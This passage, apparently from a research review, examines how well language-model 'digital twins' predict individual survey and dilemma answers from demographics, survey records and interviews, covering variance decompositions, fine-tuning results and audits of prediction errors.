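A simulated openness score may therefore partly measure the model's associations between answers about openness. Someone who uses such scores to study what correlates with openness could get a result that does not hold for people. Zhang and Ma corrected most of the errors in average trait scores with a sample of real answers, but this hardly improved the correlations across people on individual items.

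They also used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether models can take account of when people answered. Adding the date or a description of current events to the prompt changed the accuracy of three models by no more than half a point, although the models usually identified the period correctly. Giving a model today's date is therefore unlikely to compensate for an outdated survey record.

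### A German household panel

The most favourable results for survey records come from a panel that was not designed for simulations. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984 on work, income, housing, health, family and other topics. They drew 500 participants from the 2023 wave, each with 949 usable answers. They used three models with publicly available weights because the panel's licence did not allow them to send the data to companies such as OpenAI. Each model always received 38 demographic answers and up to 728 others, and had to predict 183 held-out answers.

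These are the results for Qwen 3, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Input | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 65–66% | 0 |
| Demographics | 70.6% | 0.265 |
| Demographics and 182 answers | 70.6% | 0.248 |
| Demographics and 364 answers | 73.2% | 0.351 |
| Demographics and 546 answers | 75.4% | 0.434 |
| Demographics and 728 answers | 76.2% | 0.504 |

(Accuracy here is closeness for numbers and rating scales, and exact matching for questions whose options have no order.)

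Predictions made with the full record scored 10.8 points higher than predictions made with no information, compared with a gap of 1.4 points in Peng and colleagues' study. With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3's correlation rose to 0.590, the highest in the study and three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' study. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, but it reached 74.8% with demographics alone, so the other 728 answers added only four points.

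Most of the improvement came on questions where the generic answer is often wrong. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by how accurate the predictions were without any information about the respondent. Adding the full record to demographics gained 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 on the easiest. Depending on the model, the simulated respondents' answers had between 88% and 107% of the human spread on average, so simulated respondents don't have to be too much alike.

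Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality and cognitive tests in the American records. That may be true, but the German test was also considerably easier because its 183 held-out questions were a random fifth of the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues predicted answers to separate studies. Only 7 of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about migration, housing, work and income, and other answers in the record can nearly settle such questions. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but a person's job title, for example, is still a strong clue to their income. The panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, who probably differ sharply from other residents on the 41 questions about migration and integration. Park and colleagues likewise found that personal data helped much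 more with predicting facts than attitudes.

Kinzinger and Hartmann found no detectable difference between adding answers in random order and starting with the questions that divided people most. They conclude that the total number of answers is what matters. This need not conflict with Zhang and Ma's finding that a relevant subset does nearly as well as a full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test selection by relevance, and a question can divide people without being relevant to the one the model has to answer. A longer record is also more likely to include something relevant by chance.

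They also conclude that any company with a varied panel of customer answers can now build simulated respondents. Their results support using such respondents to fill in missing answers to the kinds of questions the panel already covers. Peng and colleagues tested something closer to predicting how customers will react to an unfamiliar product or advertisement, and found that the records added almost nothing to accuracy.

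## Repeated answers: separating the average answer, the person and noise

The predictions in the 19 new studies may be weak because people's answers are unstable, or because the model missed lasting differences between people. Ahn and colleagues distinguish between these explanations using data in which the same people answered the same questions twice. Most of the difference between a person's answer and the average persists from one survey to the next, and the model misses about nine-tenths of this lasting difference.

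### Splitting an answer into parts

The method first puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer x on a scale from a to b becomes 100 × (x − a)/(b − a). It then splits each answer in three steps:

- answer = item mean + deviation
- deviation = stable signal + noise
- stable signal = general tendency + question-specific part

The general tendency is how much higher or lower a person answers than other people, averaged over all the questions. The question-specific part is the rest of the stable signal, such as liking one proposal more than the person's usual enthusiasm would predict. Ahn and colleagues call these the "person signal" and the "person-by-item signal". Noise is everything that differs between the two occasions, including slips, moods and real changes of mind.

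Suppose four people rate two proposals, free museum entry and a ban on private fireworks, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), then rate both again a month later. The deviations are in brackets.

| Person | Museums, first | Museums, second | Fireworks, first | Fireworks, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 95 (+25) | 95 (+25) | 25 (−15) | 25 (−15) |
| Leo | 55 (−15) | 75 (+5) | 65 (+25) | 45 (+5) |
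| Mona | 65 (−5) | 65 (−5) | 35 (−5) | 35 (−5) |
| Nils | 65 (−5) | 45 (−25) | 35 (−5) | 55 (+15) |
| Item mean | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The variance of the deviations is the average of their squares, which is 225 on each occasion. To find how much of this is stable, we multiply each first deviation by the second deviation for the same person and question, then average the eight products. The result, 125, is the covariance between the two occasions. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, it tends to cancel out in the average, so the covariance estimates the variance of the stable signal. This gives 125/225, or 56%, of the variance as stable and 44% as noise.

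This calculation works only for the group. Kira gave identical ratings both times, but we can't tell from her two answers how much of her +25 for museums comes from a settled view and how much from being in a good mood on both occasions.

A person's general tendency is the average of their deviations over the two proposals. Kira and Leo average +5 on both occasions, and Mona and Nils average −5. The product of each person's two averages has a mean of 25, so the general tendency accounts for 25/225, or 11%, of the variance. The other 100 points of stable variance, 44% of the total, are question-specific.

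In symbols, the deviation of person p on question i and occasion t is

d = θ(p) + γ(p,i) + e(p,i,t),

where θ is the general tendency, γ is the question-specific part and e is noise. The stable share is (var θ + var γ)/(var θ + var γ + var e). Ahn and colleagues estimate the variances with a random-effects model instead of the simple averages above. With few questions, the question-specific parts don't fully cancel out when averaged, and the simple method would count some of them as general tendency.

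### A score based on deviations

To score a model, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of deviations over all pairs of people and questions, then square it:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) and (prediction − item mean)]²

A predictor earns no credit for knowing that most people like free museums, because the subtraction removes this from both sides.

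Suppose a simulated respondent predicts that Kira and Leo will each rate museums 90 and fireworks 60, and that Mona and Nils will each rate them 80 and 50. It correctly identifies Kira and Leo as the two who tend to give higher ratings. The predicted deviations are +20 for Kira and Leo and +10 for Mona and Nils. Their correlation with the deviations in the second survey is 1/3, so the de-meaned R² is 11%, the highest score possible from knowing only people's general tendencies.

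The same predictions are off by an average of 17.5 points on the second set of ratings, while predicting the item mean for everyone is off by 12.5. The simulated respondent's predictions have the larger error because they overestimate support for both proposals by 15 points.

### Most of the deviation is stable

Only one dataset in the analysis, Twin-2K-500, has repeated answers. Its panel answered the same questions a median of about four weeks apart. The calculation covers 2,057 people and 49 questions, with predictions from GPT-4.1-mini given each person's survey record. Ahn and colleagues compared the model's predictions with people's own earlier answers by scoring both against the later answers.

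| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific part | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variance, and the question-specific part is about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency. The model's de-meaned R² is 5.28%.

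If predictions are unrelated to the noise, the highest expected score for any predictor is 61.2%. It would be harsh to fault a model for scoring lower, because people's own earlier answers do too, but the model does poorly even compared with those answers. The correlation between the two sets of human deviations is 0.612, so the earlier answers would score only 0.612², or about 37%. Noise in the earlier answers also explains why they recover just 58% of the question-specific part. That part has a variance of 54.8, and nearly all the noise, about 37.5, is mixed in with it, so the signal makes up about 59% of the combined variance.

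General traits can still help predict answers even though the general tendency's share is small. Conservatism, for instance, raises a person's answers to some questions and lowers them on others, so over a mixed set of questions its effects largely cancel out of the person's average and appear in the question-specific part. The general tendency captures only traits that push most answers in the same direction, such as a habit of marking scales generously. Its share also depends on which questions the researchers pool. It is 18.9% among ten questions about support for policies and 2.6% among the 29 questions outside that task.

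### The item mean beats the model in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues compared four sets of published surrogates with the item mean. They calculated each mean from other participants' answers, so that nobody's own answer could influence the prediction.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | GPT-4.1, full survey record | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
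| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini, full survey record | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

Argyle and colleagues made the election survey predictions, which are scored here on four attitude questions. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its model was trained on 170 of them, and the table shows results for the other 40. For most datasets, accuracy measures how close the predicted answer is to the actual one, but the exact definition varies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

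The item mean is better by 1.1 to 2.9 points, but like the majority answer, it has the advantage of using other people's answers to the question being tested.

The models' predictions still contained some information about individuals. In the 19-study data, Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each person's predictions to another participant in the same study and recalculated the de-meaned R². They did this 10,000 times, and it never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% when the predictions were matched to the correct people.

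The models lose partly because they predict the wrong averages, like the simulated respondent in the museum example. GPT-4.1's averages were generally higher for questions with higher human averages (a correlation of 0.77), but its averages were off by a mean of 8.6 points out of 100. Subtracting the model's own average from its predictions, instead of the human average, removes these errors and raises the de-meaned R² from 4.44% to 5.70%.

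This suggests that, when item means are available, researchers could use the predictions better by starting from the item mean and adding a suitably scaled version of the model's deviation for each person. That should be slightly more accurate than the item mean alone. With an R² of 5.7%, the root-mean-square error would fall by about 3%.

In the election survey, the relatively high average score comes mostly from two questions. The squared correlation was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but 5% for interest in politics and 0.05% for patriotism.

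### Richer input raises the score from a low base

In the 19-study data, Ahn and colleagues also compared inputs with the model (GPT-4.1) and its settings fixed. The last two columns show the percentage points of variance in deviations that the model recovered from each part. These values come from separate calculations and don't add up to the de-meaned R².

| Input | De-meaned R² | Correlation of deviations | General tendency | Question-specific part |
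|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.10% | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 0.15 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Full survey record | 4.44% | 0.21 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The full record scores 44 times as high as no information and twice as high as demographics. These ratios alone can exaggerate the record's value because the model started near zero. The record's score of 4.44% is still a small part of the roughly 61% that may be stable. More than half of its advantage over demographics seems to come from the general tendency, which the model could not learn from demographics.

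Squaring the correlations also makes the improvement look larger. The correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.21. Even with ideal scaling, the typical error would shrink by only about 1.2%, so Peng and colleagues could find that the record clearly improved correlations but barely changed accuracy.

Participants in the 19 studies answered each question only once, so the stable share of their answers is assumed to be the same as in Twin-2K-500. Under that assumption, the model recovers 9% of the question-specific part when given the full record. Answers to the new questions may well be less stable, especially where people had to react to unfamiliar material. If the retest correlation were only 0.30, the question-specific part would shrink from 47.8% to 16.6% of the variance, and the model would recover about a quarter of it. Unstable answers could therefore explain much of the shortfall in the 19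 studies, but they would have to be very unstable to explain most of it.

Changing the model or the prompt made little difference. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81% and DeepSeek 3.44%. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step gave 4.27%. On Twin-2K-500, seven other combinations of model, prompt and format scored between 3.87% and 6.21%.

### How much the records contain

To estimate how much one could learn from the records, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to each question. This method uses a weighted sum of the answers in a person's record to predict that person's deviation, and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It learned the weights from other participants' answers to the same question.

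The regression scored 9.00% in the 19-study data and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted. But the regression could learn from hundreds of people which recorded answers matter for a given question, while a language model must rely on general knowledge for this.

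Even with that help, the regression's score in Twin-2K-500 is a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling. Better models could probably get more out of these records, although the more flexible decision trees that Peng and colleagues trained on them did no better than the regression. Much of the stable signal may not be in the records.

*Probable but Not Valid* gives an example in which the input seems to be the main limit. It tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text, on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey had 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. The models received eleven facts about each person, such as age, position and sector. All 14 forecast answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other respondents did, mainly because their average forecasts were wrong. Yet they ranked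 people about as well as a regression that used the same facts and was trained on 163 respondents. The regression improved on the answer frequencies by only 1.0%, so a better model could have gained almost nothing more from these facts.

### Fine-tuning widened the spread but lost individuals

If language models don't know which parts of a record matter, further training on human answers might teach them. Two of the datasets include a fine-tuned model and its original version:

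| | 19 new studies, before and after | Twin-2K-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, compared with people's answers | 63%, 93% | 58%, 72% |
| Question-specific part recovered, in points of variance | 4.3, 1.7 | 5.7, 0.5 |
| Correlation between predicted and human item means | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.70, 0.29 |
| Average error in the item means, in points out of 100 | 8.6, 20.3 | 11.5, 11.8 |

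The fine-tuned models gave more varied answers but were worse at predicting each person's answers. Comparing only the distributions could therefore make them look better. With so little information about individuals, widening the predictions to match the human spread mostly adds error.

These tests of fine-tuning had limitations. For the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce the panel's earlier answers, not answers to the new questions. They reported that this model followed instructions less well, so some of the decline may be due to general damage to the model. Twin-2K-500 describes training GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people's data but does not report how those people were chosen or exactly what the training optimised.

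The SocSci210 models had a higher de-meaned R² on the 170 studies used in training than on 40 new ones. One version, trained to reproduce people's answers, scored 7.57% on the training studies and 0.73% on the new ones. Another, trained to prefer the answers people gave over alternatives, scored 3.65% and 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, without any such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77%. This comparison isn't exact because the developers fine-tuned a different model, but there is little sign that what the models learned carried over to new studies.

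Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, but they trained on other people's answers to the same questions they tested. Fine-tuning may therefore work much like the ridge regression, by learning what predicts answers to a particular question, which helps little with new questions.

### Policy questions and the rest

Recovery averages a tenth but differs sharply between questions. In one Twin-2K-500 task, people said how much they supported ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each. Ahn and colleagues compared both sets of answers with the 29 questions outside this task. Figures are percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

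| Questions | Stable question-specific part | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

People had stable, individual views on all three sets of questions. The model recovered about a quarter of these views on the policies and less than a hundredth on the other 29 questions.

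A plausible explanation is that the record includes each person's party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting whether they support a policy. They help less in predicting what the person thinks others support, and perhaps not at all in predicting how the person will respond to a puzzle or a hypothetical purchase. Ahn and colleagues point out that the comparison can't establish this explanation, because the model may also be better at using political information than other kinds. The two policy sets also used different scales, with five options for people's own views and a slider from 0 to 100 for their estimates of others' support.

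Relevance seems to matter more than the subject being political, because political questions were among the harder ones to predict in the 19 studies.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Across 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 experiments, the median correlation between predictions and answers was only 0.028 after removing the average for each experimental condition. In the framing experiment, the effect was similar in size for simulated respondents and people (0.94 and 0.76 standard deviations), but the correlation with individual answers was 0.003.

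Another test used a survey of 1,056 Democrats and Republicans, who rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. For four of the six models, the correlations averaged between 0.19 and 0.22. GPT-5.4, the best of them, did only slightly better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. These correlations compare people within the same party, so a model could not achieve them just by predicting that Democrats prefer Democrats.

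The squared correlation also limits how many human participants the predictions can replace. A researcher can combine a small human sample with predictions for many other people and use the human answers to correct the model's average error. At best, this reduces the variance of an estimated average by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. For the most predictable of the 12 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.26, the maximum reduction is 6.7%, equivalent to about 7% more participants. Wang and colleagues simulated recruiting only 90% of the original number of participants. In 500 simulations of each comparison, the predictions never made up for the missing 10%.

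### Why interviews may still help with attitudes

None of the four datasets contains an interview transcript, so Ahn and colleagues tested whether demographics and closed survey answers reveal a person's question-specific views, not whether a two-hour interview does. Most of the models were also old when the study appeared, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, which makes it less likely that a newer model would change the results completely, but the study did not test the latest models.

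The analysis also covers only questions with ordered answers and fixed endpoints, which excludes unordered choices, such as whom someone voted for, and open-ended numerical estimates. On the 16 Twin-2K-500 questions with five-point scales, the de-meaned R² was 14.3%, and on the ten with scales from 0 to 100, it was 0.9%, so the overall figure of 5.28% would change considerably with a different mix of questions.

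The General Social Survey has a very different mix of questions. Many concern long-held attitudes and facts about people's lives, and the inputs that Park and colleagues used were often directly relevant to them. They estimated that the interviews contained the answers to one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Interviews raised accuracy to about ten points above that of predicting the majority answer, whereas predictions from the survey records in Ahn and colleagues' analysis were less accurate than the item mean.

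The correlations in the interview study are also much higher. For questions with ordered answers, predictions from interviews and survey records together had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 between people's original and retest answers. These are latent correlations, which estimate how closely the views underlying the answer options are related. They tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, so squaring 0.64 would exaggerate the contrast with 5.28%. But the gap is probably too large to come from the choice of statistic alone.

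On tests that had little to do with their inputs, such as the economic games, Park and colleagues got results similar to Ahn and colleagues'. Both studies are consistent with the idea that personal information helps when it is relevant to the question and does very little otherwise.

Researchers could check this by applying Ahn and colleagues' method to the interview study, which has repeated answers from more than 1,000 people. This would show how much of the question-specific part a transcript recovers, and whether it recovers more than a survey record does. The calculation needs only people's answers on both occasions and the model's predictions, not the private transcripts. Park and colleagues make the survey answers and predictions available for academic use on request.

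## Reading transcripts and explanations to find why predictions fail

Accuracy scores show how often predictions fail but not why. If an interview contains nothing relevant to a question, the interviewer should have asked something else, and a better model won't help much. If the model misuses relevant evidence, a better model could predict better from the same interview. Su and colleagues tried to separate these cases by having language models read the transcripts alongside the wrong predictions. Deng and colleagues compared people's explanations of their answers with the model's, and Park and colleagues counted how many survey answers could be found in an interview.

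### Four ways to get an answer wrong

Suppose Nora's cousin asks her for £2,000 to repair the van he needs for work. She can lend him all of it, lend him half, give him a smaller sum as a gift, or refuse. Nora chooses the gift, but a model that has read her interview predicts something else. There are four possible reasons:

| Failure | What Nora said in the interview | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
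| Missing evidence | She is careful with money and close to her family. | It predicted that she would lend half, which fits these remarks as well as the gift does. |
| Missed passage | She never lends money to relatives, but gives them what she can afford to lose. | It overlooked this, relied on a remark about family loyalty and predicted the full loan. |
| Passages not combined | In one answer, an unpaid loan ended a friendship. In another, she always helps relatives who are trying to earn a living. | It used only the remark about helping relatives and predicted the full loan. |
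| Wrong inference | She never lends money to relatives, but gives them what she can afford to lose. | It found this passage but concluded that she would refuse. |

Su and colleagues call these an elicitation gap, a retrieval failure, an integration failure and a reasoning failure.

### An audit of 453 errors

GPT-5 predicted each participant's answer to each of the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas from full transcripts, and 453 of its 782 predictions were wrong. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify these errors, choosing a model from a different company because language models tend to favour text from their own model family. They gave Claude the transcript, the person's answer, GPT-5's prediction and the passages GPT-5 had quoted in support. They call this the informed audit because Claude had the person's answer.

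Claude first looked for a passage that would noticeably change the probability a careful reader would give to at least one of the options. If there was none, it classified the error as missing evidence. Otherwise, it checked whether GPT-5 had quoted the passage and, if so, whether GPT-5 had failed to combine it with other passages or had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Claude had to support every claim about a transcript with an exact quotation, which a program checked.

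| Failure | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 385 | 85.0% |
| Missed passage | 17 | 3.8% |
| Passages not combined | 20 | 4.4% |
| Wrong inference | 31 | 6.8% |

The interval for missing evidence is 81.4% to 88.4%. In 60% of the cases with missing evidence, the transcript contained something related, usually a general attitude that fitted several of the options. In the other 40%, Claude found nothing related.

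A second auditor, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, labelled the same errors without seeing Claude's labels and attributed even more of them to missing evidence (90.5%). The two auditors agreed in about 91% of cases, but auditors who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. The auditors disagreed mainly about the rarer failures. The second auditor labelled as missing evidence between 39% and 47% of the errors that Claude had put in each of the three smaller groups, so the exact shares of those groups are unreliable.

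No human adjudicated the labels, and the second auditor comes from the same company as GPT-5. Both language models could overlook the same subtle passage, which would make the share of missing evidence too high.

The "missing evidence" category includes transcripts that clearly point to the wrong option as well as those that contain nothing useful. Under the audit's rules, a passage does not count as evidence if it supports the wrong prediction as strongly as the right answer. The category also includes nine cases in which the person's answer contradicted their own stated values.

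### Hindsight and the blind audit

Su and colleagues had Claude apply the same test for evidence to 60 correct predictions, and it found some in 63% of them, compared with 15% of the errors. Some of this difference is probably hindsight, since an auditor who knows that Nora chose the gift may treat a vague remark about generosity as evidence for it. Some also comes from the rule that discards evidence for a prediction that turned out to be wrong. The difference therefore probably overstates how much GPT-5's accuracy depended on having evidence.

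The blind audit avoids both problems. Claude read each transcript and the 17 dilemmas without seeing any answers or predictions. For each dilemma, it recorded whether the transcript contained relevant evidence, how strong it was and which option it favoured. Claude found evidence in 404 of the 782 cases (52%). Most of this evidence was weak. In 287 cases it was only a general disposition, in 108 it was a clearly applicable value or habit, and in 9 the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation.

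The apparent link between evidence and accuracy almost disappears in the blind audit. The reported accuracies imply that Claude found evidence for 53% of the correct predictions and 51% of the wrong ones. People whose transcripts contained evidence on more of the dilemmas were no easier to predict.

| Prediction | Accuracy where evidence exists | Accuracy where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 48.3% | 37.0% |
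| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 with no information | 43.0% | 40.1% |
| Option favoured by the evidence | 35% | – |

The option favoured by the evidence matched the person's answer only 35% of the time. Random guessing would get 25–33% right on these questions, and the majority answer got 48.3% right in the same cases. GPT-5 would therefore probably have done worse if it had followed the transcripts more closely. Only the majority answer was clearly more accurate where evidence existed than where it didn't, so Claude evidently found evidence more often when people later gave a conventional answer.

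The second auditor got results similar to Claude's, which suggests that Claude didn't simply misread the transcripts. It found evidence in 46% of cases and favoured the person's answer in 34% of those. The auditors agreed on whether evidence existed in 81% of cases (kappa 0.63), and where both found some, they favoured the same option 84% of the time. The transcripts therefore seem to give a fairly consistent impression of what the person would do, but the person usually does something else. Human readers might interpret them better, which would be worth testing.

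The blind audit also changes what the 85% figure means. Claude found relevant evidence for about 230 of the 453 errors when it did not know the answers, but for only 68 when it did. The blind audit had therefore found relevant evidence for at least 162 of the errors classified as missing evidence. In most of them, that evidence probably pointed to the wrong option.

Su and colleagues conclude that their interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". People describe their values in general terms, which often don't settle what to do when two values conflict. The explanations people give for past decisions may also be rationalisations. Both ideas are plausible, but people's answers may simply have been unstable. An auditor would also classify that as missing evidence, so the audits can't rule it out without a retest.

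### Rules, harmony and obligations

In the 31 wrong inferences, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules. In the dilemma about a suspect with too little evidence against them, it predicted that participants would release the suspect and continue investigating, but they chose something more cautious or more dependent on the situation. It also tended to predict that people would preserve harmony. When a friend kept cancelling plans, it predicted that participants would talk things through, but they withdrew or set a boundary. When obligations conflicted, it predicted solutions that honoured all of them, but participants picked a single practical option.

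Similarly, the simulated respondents in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tended to behave more sensibly than people do. For example, they were more likely than the human participants to choose what to view online so as to influence what a website would recommend later.

These defaults were identified from a small number of errors, and the second auditor would classify about 12 of the 31 as missing evidence. A default can also be a good guess. GPT-5 was right about 70% of participants on the dilemma about conflicting obligations, its best result on any of the 17. The defaults may matter more when the transcript contains no useful evidence, but Su and colleagues describe them only among the reasoning failures.

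### Comparing people's explanations with the model's

Deng and colleagues asked participants to explain their reactions to the advertising, so they could compare the model's stated reasons with the person's. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate each response in the AI-interviewed group for relevance and for reasoning similarity, each from 0 to 4. Relevance is how much of the person's explanation can be traced back to their interview. Reasoning similarity, which the paper calls "reasoning fidelity", is how closely the model's explanation matches the person's.

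In one case with a low similarity score, the participant was a 72-year-old whose old window frames had rotted. This person cared most about reducing draughts, because that would bring an immediate benefit, and did not care whether a window would last another 30 years. The model had been given the participant's age but drew the opposite conclusion from it, and its simulated respondent ranked durability first, explaining that "at this stage in my life, I want things that last".

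The researchers then estimated how accuracy changes when one rating rises by a point and the other stays the same:

| Rating | Rating accuracy (closeness) | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.029 | +0.117 |
| Reasoning similarity | +0.085 | +0.338 |

All four relationships are statistically significant, and similarity has about three times the effect of relevance on both scores. But similar reasoning is partly a result of a correct prediction, because the model wrote its explanation together with its prediction. If it puts the same claim first as the person did, both explanations will be about that claim. We therefore can't conclude from these effects that faulty reasoning matters three times as much as missing evidence.

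A relevant interview should also help the model reason like the person, and the ratings of relevance and similarity were correlated at 0.50 to 0.61. Holding similarity constant removes this benefit of relevance. When Deng and colleagues replaced similarity with a measure of reasoning style, the coefficient for relevance rose to 0.259 for rankings, 0.086 for mailers and 0.049 for commercials.

The ratings are sometimes doubtful. One participant explained a ranking with a single sentence, "Quality of work is important when purchasing windows." The simulated respondent wrote mostly about draughts and comfort, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the similarity of their reasoning at 3 out of 4. The model also gave both ratings in the same reply, which may have made them more alike.

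#### More analytical explanations

The models' explanations are also more analytical than people's. GPT-4o-mini rated each explanation from 0 (a gut reaction) to 4 (fully deliberate reasoning), without being told whether a person or a model had written it. For mailers, the average rating was 1.31 for people and 2.18 for simulated respondents. The averages were 1.60 and 2.23 for commercials, and 2.50 and 2.74 for the ranked claims.

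About 15% of the points people made were direct reactions to what they saw or heard, such as the colours or the tone of a voice, compared with 3% for the simulated respondents. The simulated respondents relied more on the background of the person being simulated, perhaps because the prompt contained so much of it.

This difference in style explains little of the inaccuracy. It was largest for mailers and commercials, where it was not significantly related to accuracy. It was associated with worse predictions only for the ranked claims, where people and simulated respondents differed least. Telling a model to sound more impulsive is therefore unlikely to improve its predictions much.

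#### Giving the model the person's own reasons

Deng and colleagues also gave the model each person's explanation of the response it had to predict, along with that person's reactions to a similar item. This supplied most of the evidence the model had been missing. Rating accuracy reached 0.815 and ranking agreement 0.611, so the model still put about a fifth of the pairs of claims in the wrong order.

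Some of these remaining errors may come from incomplete explanations rather than faulty reasoning. The researchers asked people to explain their ranking and why they preferred their first choice, but an answer that covers only the first choice doesn't show how the person ordered the other two claims. A model that always identified the first claim and guessed the order of the others would score 0.667 on average, close to the actual result. Ratings have a similar problem, since someone who writes that they liked the photographs could have given the mailer a 4 or a 5.

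### Answers that an interview states or implies

In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, many of the answers to the survey questions can be found in the interviews. For 200 participants, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the whole transcript and judge whether the person's answer to each of the 150 scored questions was stated or implied. Claude found 10.5% of the answers stated in the transcripts and another 30.9% implied, about four in ten in total.

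| Questions | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and voting | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Some implied answers are nearly certain. For example, a participant who said "I've been on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work. Other answers are less certain, such as a view on the death penalty inferred from a participant's description of themselves as very liberal. Inferring answers from a general attitude worked badly for the dilemmas, but political ideology predicts opinions on political questions better.

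No transcript stated how the person would play the economic games, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Missing evidence is a convincing explanation for why the interviews did not improve those predictions.

An earlier analysis of 59 participants tested whether the interview's advantage could be explained by survey answers that were stated in the transcript or could be inferred from it. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compare each survey question with each interview answer, about 21,500 pairs per person. For each pair, the model classified whether the interview answer contained the survey answer and, separately, whether the survey answer could be inferred from it. The researchers then removed the questions that were easiest to answer in these ways and measured normalised accuracy on the rest.

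Removing the 30 questions most likely to have a stated answer still left the interview 9.5 points ahead of demographics. Removing another 30 that were easy to infer reduced the lead to 8.0 points. Stated answers and easy inferences therefore both contribute, but much of the advantage remains unexplained. The model may combine many weak clues, none of which would support a confident inference alone. Labels assigned by checking one interview answer at a time would miss this.

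The later labels, based on whole transcripts, may understate the share of answers that a transcript implies. Claude made both these labels and the study's predictions, and it may miss the same clues in both tasks.

### Missing evidence or faulty use

For the dilemmas, missing or misleading evidence seems to be the bigger problem. The informed auditor found usable evidence in 68 of the cases GPT-5 got wrong. If GPT-5 had gotten all of them right, its accuracy on the 17 dilemmas would have risen from 42% to 51%. By the second auditor's labels, it would have risen to only about 48%. Both estimates are generous, since even good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

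For survey questions, there is more to gain from using the evidence better. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants, its accuracy with the same kind of input rose by about six points, closing more than half of its gap to people's retest agreement. Part of this gain may come from learning how people usually answer each question. But the version fine-tuned with only demographics did much worse, so the trained model must have got a lot of information from the interviews and records.

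This result also points to a problem with the four-way classification, because whether evidence exists depends on what the reader knows. Suppose people who have lost money on a loan to a friend usually choose gifts over loans. A model trained on many people's answers could learn this pattern and use it to predict Nora's choice. An auditor who doesn't know the pattern would label the evidence as missing. Ahn and colleagues' regression, which learned from other participants' answers, likewise extracted two to three times as much usable information from survey records as the language models did.

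The 85% figure therefore shows how rarely two current language models could find useful evidence for the dilemmas. A trained model might find more, but 46 participants are too few to train one. The advertising study had both problems. Its participants' reactions often depended on things the interviews never covered, and the model also misread facts it had, as in the 72-year-old's case. The study's regressions can't establish which problem caused more errors.

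### Why the model's citations don't settle it

GPT-5 quoted passages to support its predictions, so reading them might show why some predictions failed. Such quotations seem to be mostly genuine. When Su and colleagues repeated the study with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, they checked 1,525 of that model's quotations, and 97% appeared word for word in the transcripts. Three people also checked GPT-5's labels for 120 predictions, including whether each quotation came from the core answers or the follow-ups, and agreed with 88% of the labels.

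But a genuine quotation may still be irrelevant. Although the prompt allowed it to cite nothing, GPT-5 cited something for 95% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. The blind audit found relevant evidence for only 52%. Of the 385 errors classified as missing evidence, 366 came with a citation.

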